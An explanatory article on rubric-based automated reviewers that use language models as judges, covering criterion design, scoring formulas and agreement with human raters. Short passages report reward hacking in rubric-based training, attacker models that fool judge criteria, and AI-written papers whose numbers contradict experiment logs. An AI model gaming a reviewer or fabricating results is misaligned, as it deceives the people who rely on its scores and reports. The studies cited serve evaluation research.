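# Automated review from explicit quality rubrics and its agreement with human reviewers

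## What a rubric-based automated reviewer is

A rubric-based automated reviewer is a system that checks a piece of work, such as a school essay, a research paper or a chatbot's answer, against written quality criteria and returns verdicts, a score or a written review. Most systems since 2023 use a large language model to do the checking. The criteria are in ordinary language, so a teacher or a journal editor can write them without programming. These systems appeal mainly because careful human readers are slow, expensive and scarce.

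### One report, four criteria

An editor might receive a four-page report claiming that text-message reminders cut missed appointments at a dental clinic by a fifth. The editor handles many such reports and wants to know four things about each: whether the evidence supports the main claim, whether a reader could repeat the method from the description, whether the report states its limits, and whether it cites a source that does not exist.

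The editor's list is a rubric, a written set of criteria, often with score levels and weights. Each criterion is one requirement that is judged separately. The judge model is the language model that decides whether the report meets a criterion. Its decision on one criterion for one piece of work is a verdict, here either "met" or "not met". The automated reviewer is the whole system, made up of the judge model, the rubric, the instructions, and the rule that turns verdicts into a score.

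To check whether the verdicts are any good, the editor asks three researchers to read the report and answer the same four questions. Their majority answer on each criterion is the reference label that the automated verdict has to match.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge model's verdict | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the main claim | 3 | met | met |
| A reader could repeat the method | 2 | met | met |
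| The report states its limits | 1 | not met | not met |
| The report cites an invented source | −3 | not met | met |

The weights in this example are made up, but the formula comes from *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for building such reviewers. It adds up the weights of the criteria met, divides by the total of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The researchers' labels give (3 + 2 − 3) / 6, or 0.33, while the judge model's verdicts give 5 / 6, or 0.83. The judge model agrees with the researchers on three of the four verdicts, yet it gives a high score to a report with a fabricated citation. A judge model that cannot look up the citation can only assess whether it seems plausible.

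Such penalties are common in practice. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers received rubrics that subtract points for hallucinations, which are material that a language model has made up.

### Holistic and analytic rubrics, single works and pairs

The editor's rubric is analytic, meaning that it splits quality into criteria that are judged separately. A holistic rubric gives the whole work a single score. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) used a holistic rubric to score American pupils' argumentative essays from 1 to 6. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a page on school tests by the state education department (Massachusetts DESE), describes a small analytic rubric, with up to 4 or 5 points for the development of ideas, depending on the grade level, and up to 3 for standard English. Estonia's school-leaving essay has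 a larger analytic rubric, with nine categories worth 0 to 3 points each. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026), language models marked these categories one at a time.

Scoring criteria separately makes a good impression of the prose less likely to influence the verdict on the method, lets people measure agreement on each criterion, and shows an author what to fix. But quality may not divide neatly into criteria. Williamson (2024), in *Validity of Automated Scoring*, an essay first published in 2003, holds that no rubric can explain the basis on which people judge a complex performance. That objection seems fair for persuasiveness but weak for invented sources, where a holistic score could hide the fact the editor most needs to know.

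An automated reviewer can also either score one work at a time or compare two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which made "LLM-as-a-judge" a standard term, describes both methods and their drawbacks. Scoring works separately can miss small differences between them, and the scores tend to drift when the judge model changes. With comparisons, the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of works. Four answers need four separate scores but six pairings, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

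People seem to find it easier to compare documents than to score them against a rubric. Yang and colleagues gave 51 lawyers 30 legal tasks, each with documents at three levels of quality. The researchers produced these by instructing a language model to be excellent, good or intermediate. Lawyers asked to pick the better of two documents chose the higher-level one 67% of the time, at a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment. Rubric scores ranked the higher-level document first only 54% of the time (counting a tie as half) and took 4.7 minutes. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, documents of different quality earned the same points.

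The data give reasons to interpret the gap cautiously. The better documents were also longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate, under a simplifying assumption, that about two-thirds of the margin by which the lawyers' choices exceeded chance was associated with length. The rubrics may also have measured something other than what the instructions varied. In addition, a comparison ranks two reports without showing whether either is acceptable, so one will rank higher even if both cite invented sources. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics grading, therefore assigns single scoring to tasks that need an absolute judgment, such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

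### From counting words to reading criteria

Computers marked essays long before they could process a rubric. In 1967, Ellis Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described a program that measured 30 features of each of 272 school essays, such as the number of commas, prepositions and spelling errors, and the average word length. At least four teachers had judged each essay, and a regression found the feature weights that best predicted their marks. The weighted features correlated with those marks at .71, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

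In a further test, Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to mark another 138. His table, headed "Which One is the Computer?", showed the correlations between each pair of the five judges (four people and one computer), which ranged from .44 to .61.

Page openly distinguished the qualities that matter to a human judge from the features the program counted in their place. He called a quality such as apt word choice a "trin", for intrinsic, and a measurable substitute such as the share of uncommon words a "prox", for approximation. The program largely ignored order, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have barely changed the counts.

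Later systems kept the method and improved the features. Education Week (1995) described a version of Page's software tuned on 1,014 human-marked essays from an examination for teachers, and noted that it still could not "read" an essay as an English teacher does. E-rater, a successor, added measures of grammar, usage and discourse, and according to *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026), such systems passed a correlation of .70 with human marks in standardised tests. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS acknowledged in 2013, as cited in Aull's *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (2024), that the systems did not directly check whether an essay's reasoning held up, how strong its evidence was or whether its facts were right. They therefore could not directly check whether a claim in the dental report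 is supported or a source is invented.

Language models let an automated reviewer work from written criteria, without people first marking a thousand examples. Adding a criterion now took only a sentence, and the criterion could concern content as well as style. Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model*, had a version of GPT-3 score 12,100 essays by learners of English. The same year, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. A model could also give a written reason for its verdict, though Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such reasons are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

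Page derived his weights from human marks, so his scores were on the human scale by construction. A judge model that receives only a rubric has no human marks to set its scale. Rangel and Davalos gave the official rubric and 1,000 essays to 18 open-weight models and measured agreement with human raters by a form of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The best model reached 0.60. A formula using only essay length, a prox from the 1960s, reached 0.69 after being fitted to 100 human-scored essays.

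Length and the three best models together reached 0.76, about the level of two human raters (0.745), so the models were still detecting something that length misses. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest proprietary model in the study, reached 0.75 from the rubric alone. That figure comes from only 50 essays and has an interval from 0.59 to 0.85, but it suggests that the missing anchor matters less for the newest models.

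The rubric may guide less of the judging than the term "rubric-based" implies. When Yoshida (2025) replaced a detailed essay rubric with a simplified one, three of four models scored about as accurately as before.

### Four uses, and what an error costs in each

Marking is the oldest use of automated review, and an error there affects an individual pupil. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reported that a technical fault in 2025 gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts school tests. That was under 0.2% of the essays, but a teacher in Lowell who reread one of them raised its score from 0 to 6 out of 7. Human marking is also imperfect. In Estonia in 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 upper-secondary essays needed a third marker, usually because the first two marks were too far apart, and 60% of 96 appeals led to a higher mark. European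 Union law classes exam-marking systems as high-risk, and Karjus and colleagues interpret it as ruling out fully automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control.

Developers and researchers also use automated reviewers to grade the answers of AI systems. No single answer matters much, and random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of verdicts. Consistent bias is more dangerous because it can determine which system ranks first. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria, using two judge models. Both ranked Google's system first and OpenAI's second, but the gap between them was statistically significant under one judge model (p = 0.003) and not under the other (p = 0.219). Without knowing it, a buyer who saw only one of these results would have the wrong degree of confidence in the ranking.

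Reviewing research is a newer use that some conferences have begun to try. A wrong "not met" on the dental report's main claim may delay the author by months, but the author will notice and object, whereas nobody objects when the reviewer passes an invented source, and later papers may cite the report. A written review can also misdescribe the paper. In a small demonstration with ten papers, Rao and Callison-Burch had a language model write peer reviews and graded the reviews against ten criteria. Revising the instructions once, based on the criteria the reviews had failed, raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85, but failures of factual grounding remained.

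The fourth use is supplying the reward in training. In reinforcement learning a model produces several answers, the automated reviewer scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Here an error does not stay an error about one answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge model's score as a sum:

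score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias, unlike noise, favours particular kinds of answer, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training with rubric scores, reports a case in which answers earned credit by asserting that they were correct. More accurate verdicts do not fully remove the problem, because the rubric may be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model can satisfy every listed criterion while its answers get worse on qualities the rubric omits, such as relevance or concision.

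### Two questions

How far anyone should rely on an automated reviewer depends on whether it judges work as people do, and whether it still does so once somebody produces work specifically to get a good review from it.

Page's program shows why an answer to one does not settle the other. Its marks tracked the teachers' marks well on essays by pupils who were writing for teachers. But a pupil who knows that the computer counts long words can use more of them, and Aull lists other tactics that work on such systems, like scattering "however" through the text and avoiding sentence fragments. These tactics can raise the score without improving the essay. The score is then a proxy score, a number that stands in for the quality people care about, and the agreement measured on the earlier essays is no longer evidence that the score reflects that quality.

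## Writing the quality criteria

How closely an automated reviewer can match people depends first on the criteria they write for it. A judge model asked only to look for "a good report" has to use its own idea of one, which may differ from the editor's. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that lists only "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge model using this rubric may give a high score to a fluent answer that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30, because the rubric doesn't refer to the policy. Roy and colleagues consider the same judge model with two different rubrics to be two different reviewers.

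### One requirement at a time

Each criterion should test a single requirement. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can update software documentation to an expert's standard. Suppose a new version of a program accepts several documents in one settings file. The criterion "Explains multi-document values well" would be too broad to check. Three narrower criteria can replace it: the documentation says that the program processes the documents in order, that later values take precedence, and that the program merges nested settings level by level.

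The editor's criterion "the evidence supports the main claim" has the same weakness. If the dental report gives its figures but has no comparison group, two careful readers could return opposite verdicts without disagreeing about anything in the report. The editor could ask three questions instead:

- Does the report give the number of missed appointments with and without reminders?
- Does it compare similar patients or similar months?
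- Do its figures show the fall of a fifth that it claims?

Splitting also removes a loophole, since a model trained on the scores can learn to satisfy only the easier half of a compound criterion.

Experts do not always write criteria that lead to a clear verdict. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists edited the rubrics for a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. One criterion originally read "Does the paper read as a journal-quality contribution in structure and prose?" A scientist added a second question about whether the figures were readable and properly labelled, so there is no longer a clear verdict for a well-written paper with unlabelled axes. Another edit made a success condition easier to check by changing the requirement from improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions to a substantial speed-up on at least four.

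*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically, adds that a criterion should make sense without outside references or the other criteria. This is because its judge model is given the answer and one criterion, but not the original task. Theـjudge could not use "Cites the required sources", so the criterion has to name the sources.

A drawback of splitting criteria is that narrow ones tend to overlap. Liu and colleagues found that one failure in the documentation could break several of their criteria. They tried merging the overlapping ones, but lost distinctions that mattered and went back to separate criteria.

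### Answer types, levels and evidence

A yes/no answer suits a fact, such as whether the report states its limits. The toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch also allows ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels (the evidence is weak, fair or strong), and nominal criteria, which have categories (the study is a survey, a trial or a before-and-after comparison). Nominal categories have no natural order, so the toolkit requires an explicit value between 0 and 1 for each.

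Rao and Callison-Burch tested yes/no, nominal and ordinal criteria on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge model's verdict matched the reference label for 87% of conversations on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy and for 81% on a nominal criterion for response length. On four ordinal criteria, such as helpfulness, it chose the right level 38–58% of the time and came within one level 85–93% of the time. These figures do not show that yes/no criteria are better, because the test had only one yes/no and one nominal criterion, and an exact match is harder when there are more levels. An ordinal scale also lets a reviewer record that evidence is partly convincing, which a yes/no verdict does not allow.

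Levels need descriptions, or each rater will decide separately what a 3 means. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, measured how well models agreed when grading severity. Two models from the same family had a kappa of only 0.177 without a written scale, while two from different families reached 0.662 with one. One might expect models from different families to agree less, so the scale probably explains most of the gain. The right grade was still uncertain, though. Both models graded more severely with the scale than without it, and of two clinicians who checked it, one leaned toward lower grades than those given under the scale and the other toward higher ones.

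Raters also need to know what counts as evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3 and chose the same level for 60% of them. They disagreed mostly about controls, such as vulnerability scans, that were described in documents but had no separate file or setting to inspect. The framework assigns the lower score in ambiguous cases.

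The editor needs a similar rule for a dental report that says its reminder texts are "available on request". Lee and colleagues require every number in a paper to trace to an entry in the experiment logs. In their benchmark, 85 of the 135 papers that AI agents wrote reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. A judge model that saw only the papers could not have found most of these contradictions.

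### Weights, penalties and two formulas

Weights express how much each criterion matters. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Liu and colleagues weight theirs equally because the software projects' maintainers disagreed about how to rank the less important criteria. Neither set of weights is based on measuring how much a fault harms the reader.

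The choice of formula can matter as much as the weights. For example, another report the editor receives supports its claim and states its limits, but a reader could not repeat its method, and one of its sources does not exist. The penalty for an invented source is 2.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Net points | Points with credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the main claim | 3 | met | 3 | 3 |
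| A reader could repeat the method | 2 | not met | 0 | 0 |
| The report states its limits | 1 | met | 1 | 1 |
| The report cites an invented source | −2 | met | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | 2 | 4 |
| **Divided by** | | | 6 | 8 |
| **Score** | | | **0.33** | **0.50** |

The net-points formula, which also scored the dental report, divides by the positive weights alone:

(3 + 1 − 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.33

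The avoided-fault formula treats the absence of a fault as something to earn. It would have given this report 2 points for having no invented source, and it divides by all the weights, ignoring their signs:

(3 + 1 + 0) / (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.50

An editor who accepts reports at 0.50 would reject this one under the net-points formula and accept it under the avoided-fault formula. A blank page contains no invented sources, so the avoided-fault formula gives it 2/8, or 0.25, while the net-points formula gives it 0. But the net-points formula doesn't distinguish a blank page from a report that meets none of the positive criteria and also invents a source, because it raises that report's score from −2/6 to 0.

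Most of the systems described here use net points. Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit has a variant for rubrics that contain only penalties, where the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault. Lee and colleagues' integrity rubric comes close to the avoided-fault formula, since its score is the share of all items passed and many items concern faults such as fabricated results. Papers by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the items on average, but only 4 of the 15 passed all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore count a paper as honest only if it passes every item.

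Liu and colleagues use a cap instead. A proposed edit that passes 19 of 20 criteria would normally score 95, but it can score at most 60 if the criterion it fails is critical, such as a rule against unsafe instructions. They chose 60 as a policy and did not derive it from what maintainers accept. A cap or a pass-every-item rule still suits the editor's invented source better than a weight does, because clear writing doesn't make up for inventing a source.

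### Who writes the criteria

Experts know which failures matter, and the criteria they write for a particular task can be very effective. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gave judge models pairs of answers to health questions and compared four levels of detail: no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared among many questions, and criteria physicians wrote for each question. The models picked the better answer most often with the question-specific criteria. With broader criteria, they often passed both answers, which produced a tie. However, the test was fairly easy because the worse answers came from a model instructed to follow criteria for unrelated questions.

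Expert rubrics are also slow to produce and vary with the expert. In Liu and colleagues' study, a maintainer needed roughly 30 minutes to an hour to build each one. One maintainer favoured self-contained pages, while another preferred to reveal detail in stages. Both preferences are reasonable, but when each project has only one expert, that expert's preference becomes part of the standard.

Liu and colleagues therefore had language models write the benchmark's rubrics. A research agent studies the software, which it can install and run, and its findings become draft criteria. A model from a different family then challenges any criterion that lacks specific evidence. The maintainers' own rubrics for 23 tasks contained 242 criteria. The generated rubrics covered 220 of these (90.9%), missed 17 and conflicted with 5.

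Only 59.8% of the 361 criteria in the generated rubrics matched something in the maintainers' rubrics. Of the 137 with no match, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unsaid, such as formatting conventions. With equal weights, these extra criteria can dilute the ones maintainers care about most. Still, the two kinds of rubric ranked competing edits in the same order 85% of the time. The maintainers' rubrics were also partly AI-written, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted them from the maintainers' comments before the maintainers edited and approved each criterion.

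Models do worse without that kind of research. Dhole and Agichtein found that criteria written by Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, matched the physicians' poorly when the model saw only the question, and more closely when it also saw human rubrics for similar questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *RubricBench* a substantial gap between human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs of answers.

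Different models can also apply a sensible-looking criterion inconsistently. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that criteria written by 2024 models often corresponded to human ones. When several models applied the same generated criteria to chatbot dialogue, their agreement coefficient was mostly above 0.5, but for summaries of biomedical papers it was below 0.2 on every criterion, including accuracy.

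Tkachenko and colleagues use sample answers to find bad criteria. For each criterion, they subtract the pass rate of a weaker model's answers from that of a stronger model's. If the pass rates are 40% and 90%, the difference is 0.50 and the criterion separates the two models well. If the difference is below −0.10, they delete the criterion because it favours the weaker model. They also have a model write an answer that satisfies the whole rubric, then use a reviewer model to identify what the answer still lacks. The finished rubrics ranked answers 9% more consistently with expert rubrics than the best competing method's rubrics did. The deletion rule relies on the stronger model's answers being better in every respect, so it could remove a valid criterion against a fault that stronger models commit more often.

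People's past choices between answers are another source of criteria. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a model generates rubrics by contrasting the chosen answer with the rejected one, and a filter then removes rubrics that are inconsistent with the choice. Roy and colleagues have a model list 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each of 1,000 pairs, and then merge thousands of suggestions into about 20 criteria. Some differences don't help predict people's choices. Length, for instance, may distinguish many pairs even though people choose the longer answer only about half the time. Dropping criteria that did not favour the chosen answers raised the judge model's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. These criteria can reflect only what people noticed when they chose, and they may not have noticed an invented source.

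Roy and colleagues also compared their rubrics with those of five earlier methods. AgentEval derives criteria from a description of the task, while Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric derive them from preferences. The researchers measured agreement between three judge models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. They then had an attacker model write answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. The fool rate is the share of these answers that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirmed as exploits.

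| Rubric | Agreement between judge models (alpha) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.52 | 36% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

Criteria that judge models agree on can still be easy to exploit. The judge models agreed about equally well on AgentEval's and Inverse CAI's criteria, but the attacker succeeded much more often against Inverse CAI's. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and also the lowest fool rate. Judge models can agree because the same exploit fools all of them. The fool rates are approximate, since human annotators upheld only about 73% of the exploits that the confirming model identified.

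### What the criteria leave out

Criteria that an expert has approved do not cover everything the expert will object to. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving each scientist three AI-written follow-ups to the scientist's own paper, without saying which system wrote each one. The scientists answered three questions about each follow-up. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether any criterion covered each one and, if so, whether the automated verdict matched the scientist's judgment.

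| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by a criterion | Automated verdict agrees, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the research direction? | 41 | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97.0% (94.0%) | 80.3% (83.2%) |
| Is it near the original paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 89.1% (75.3%) | 68.7% (63.6%) |

The main figures are averages across papers, and those in brackets pool all the criticisms. Pooled coverage of quality and impact is lower because the papers with the most criticisms also had the most that no criterion covered. Together, the two pooled percentages give the number of criticisms for which the automated reviewer had a relevant criterion and reached the scientist's verdict: all 41 about the direction, 104 of the 133 about weaknesses, and only 35 of the 73 about quality and impact. The last figure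 is uncertain because the sample is small, and the interval for pooled coverage in this category runs from 52% to 100%.

One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this, but the judge model passed the paper on both because it found detailed comparisons with earlier methods. The scientist did not dispute the comparisons, but objected that they did not explain the method's design. Another scientist wrote that the papers "do not tell a story", a problem that Lee and colleagues doubt any criterion could capture well.

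The perfect result on the first question is less impressive than it looks because the scientists had set the conditions behind the rubric, so they were partly agreeing with their own earlier standard. The comparison also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it cannot measure how often the automated reviewer raises complaints that a scientist would reject.

### How much detail to write

Older evidence gives little support for longer, more detailed instructions as a remedy for criteria that miss things. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) correlated models' scores with human scores on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 when it rated general quality and 0.468 when it received the name of a criterion, such as "coherence". Adding a definition and a description of every level raised it only to 0.469. The smaller Llama 3 8B gained more from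 the full rubric, rising from 0.294 to 0.352, but Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334. Similarly, Yoshida found that a simplified essay rubric worked about as well for most models.

This is probably because the models could already judge coherence reasonably well. They could not have applied a rule specific to one editor or project without being given it, but most of the criteria in that study were general.

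Newer work suggests that the kind of detail in a rubric matters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that representative examples and added context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. On one set of argumentative school essays, adding context and three sample essays raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for ideas from 0.474 to 0.552. The same additions did not raise Llama 3.1 70B's correlation for ideas, and lowered its correlation for word choice from 0.547 to 0.507. Both models date from 2024, so the effects may differ for current ones.

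Specific wording can also help a model find faults that a general instruction misses. When Liu and colleagues had a model look for fluent but empty prose, it flagged 3.2% of the documentation edits, compared with 7.6% once the instructions named particular patterns, such as redundant paraphrases and excessive bulleted lists. Nobody checked the extra cases against human judgments, so some may be false alarms.

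Tkachenko and colleagues recommend using as few criteria as will do the job, since each one adds cost and another chance of a wrong verdict. They also leave out basic requirements that any current model would meet. That makes sense for ranking strong models, because a criterion that every model passes doesn't help rank them. But the editor is deciding whether to accept a report, and should keep the check for invented sources even if 99 reports in 100 pass it.

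Detailed criteria can also help an attacker. Roy and colleagues attribute their rubrics' high initial fool rate partly to specific wording, which gave the attacker a precise target. They responded by adding more precise wording, such as clauses about what not to reward and limits on the score when a condition fails. This cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed the agreement between judge models.

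The editor would probably gain little from adding a paragraph that defines "clear". Stating that "available on request" does not count as describing the method would be more useful, because the judge model could otherwise score that case either way.

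## Producing verdicts from the criteria

The toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch applies the rubric to each report in a fairly typical way, and its instructions to the judge model are public.

### One review, step by step

Suppose the editor has added the rule about "available on request" to the criterion "A reader could repeat the method". The review of the dental report then goes like this:

1. The system turns the report into plain text, including the tables and references, and checks that all of it fits into the judge model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This prevents a verdict on half a report.
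2. It sends the judge model the text and this one criterion, with an instruction not to let the report's overall quality influence the verdict. It also states whether the criterion describes a merit or a fault, because "met" is good news about the method but bad news about an invented source.
3. The judge model replies with a verdict and one or two sentences citing specific text, here "available on request". The editor can look up the citation, so an unsupported verdict is easier to spot.
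4. The system records "met", "not met" or "cannot assess" in a fixed format. If it can't read the reply, it should ask again and log the failure. A program that silently fills in a default verdict adds errors that nobody can trace.
5. After repeating this for the other criteria, the system combines the verdicts with a formula, so the judge model cannot weigh the criteria differently from one report to the next.

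The toolkit's format puts the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have helped the model reach the verdict unless the model reasons before it replies.

Some judge models cannot accept long documents. The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) had to grade logs of AI agents that could run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments). Prometheus, a model family trained specifically for grading, accepts only 4,096 tokens.

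### When the judge model cannot tell

The toolkit's instructions allow the judge model to answer "cannot assess" only when something is missing or unreadable, not merely because a case is hard. The editor then has to decide how an abstention affects the score. Suppose the dental report describes its method in an attachment that never arrived. The evidence criterion (weight 3) is met, the limits criterion (weight 1) is not, and there is no invented source.

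| Treatment of the method criterion (weight 2) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3 / (3 + 1) | 0.75 |
| Give half credit | (3 + 1) / 6 | 0.67 |
| Give zero, or count it as failed | 3 / 6 | 0.50 |

When the judge model abstains on a criterion, the toolkit by default leaves that criterion out of the score. This is fair when the author isn't to blame for the missing information, but it also favours an author who omits a weak methods section. The default is riskier for penalties, because if the judge abstains when it cannot look up a source, the report gets the same score as one whose sources are all genuine. The editor should send those cases to a person.

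Judge models also abstain on the wrong items. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 100 chatbot conversations, the specificity criterion had a "not applicable" option. The judge model marked 16 conversations "not applicable", while the reference labels had 9, and only 6 conversations were in both groups.

### How often single verdicts are right

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of individual verdicts directly. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with an AI system's output, one criterion and a human label. The outputs are research reports in 1,615 cases (averaging 7,100 tokens) and coding agents' logs in the other 843 (averaging 49,400 tokens). Two groups labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.808). The researchers then rechecked the disagreements to settle the final labels.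 Labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work.

In the coding cases, 698 of the 843 labels are "met", so a judge model that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on "met" cases and its accuracy on "not met" cases, under which always answering "met" would score 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
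|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The human figure is slightly inflated because it compares the two groups with final labels that their own work helped to set. Even so, the best of the 18 models tested matched people on research reports and was about a point behind on coding logs. These were the leading models of spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. A small model such as Qwen3.5-9B comes close to the leading models on reports but falls far behind on logs, where the evidence may be scattered over dozens of turns.

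A four-page dental report is more like the research reports. However, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, compound or impossible to check, so their figures describe well-written criteria, and an editor has no reason to expect 94% when asking whether a paper is "interesting".

The wrong verdicts the researchers inspected were mainly of two kinds. In some cases, a model accepted partial evidence. For example, one model passed a table row that gave a study's market and main conclusion, although the criterion also required the study's title and a particular statistical test. In other cases, a model added its own requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that correctly described a software filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

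Stricter instructions make a model less likely to mark a criterion as met when it isn't, but can make it more likely to mark a criterion as unmet when it is met. An instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding logs by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An editor would have to test such an instruction on the model that will do the judging.

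### One call or several

Asking about all the criteria in a single call is cheaper because the system sends the report only once. Peng and colleagues tried this with six models on a fifth of their benchmark. For research reports, putting two to four criteria in a call changed balanced accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. For coding logs, the losses were much larger. Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 points with two criteria per call and 31.3 with four. With four or more, every model did worse than with one.

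The RAND study seems to suggest the opposite. Dev and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, score 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, and logs of agents trying to order DNA, all of which experts had already graded. They compared a single call containing the whole rubric with several more elaborate methods. The figures below are GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

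| Task | Whole rubric, one call | Criteria judged separately | Rubric rewritten by a model | Automatically tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |

The single call was best or nearly best on every task. With the best model for each task, its error ranged from about 0.04 to 0.12. The automatic tuning probably failed because its synthetic examples did not resemble the real work closely enough.

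However, Dev and colleagues measured error in the total score, where a wrong "met" and a wrong "not met" can cancel out, while Peng and colleagues counted every wrong verdict. For the essays and the harmful requests, the RAND team also had a model break a general rubric into new criteria, so both the rubric and the number of calls differed in the comparison.

The biology answers allow a cleaner comparison, because both methods used the experts' own lists of up to 22 items. Separate calls cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped the two other small models, while the two larger ones did slightly worse. Most of these differences were within the margin of error. One call therefore seems a sensible default when the editor needs only an overall grade. Separate calls are worth the extra cost when a single verdict can be enough to reject a report, such as a finding that a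 source was invented.

Separate calls can also hide how criteria relate to each other. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash mark college chemistry answers using one criterion for a full explanation and another for a partial one. On the partial criterion, the model matched the human grader for only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where the grader had not. The graders probably reserved partial credit for students who had missed full credit, but a model that sees one criterion at a time cannot infer this. Wording the criterion as "Explains the relationship partially but not fully" would have made the restriction explicit.

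### Against people who are not experts

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, given the whole rubric in one call, with non-experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 of the essays after a short training exercise, and three research assistants without advanced biology each graded all 48 biology answers. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the biology difference was not statistically significant.

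The cost difference is much clearer. One human assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays and cost $300, while the model took ten seconds and cost $0.19. Human graders paid at online crowd-work rates would still have cost more than 400 times as much as the model.

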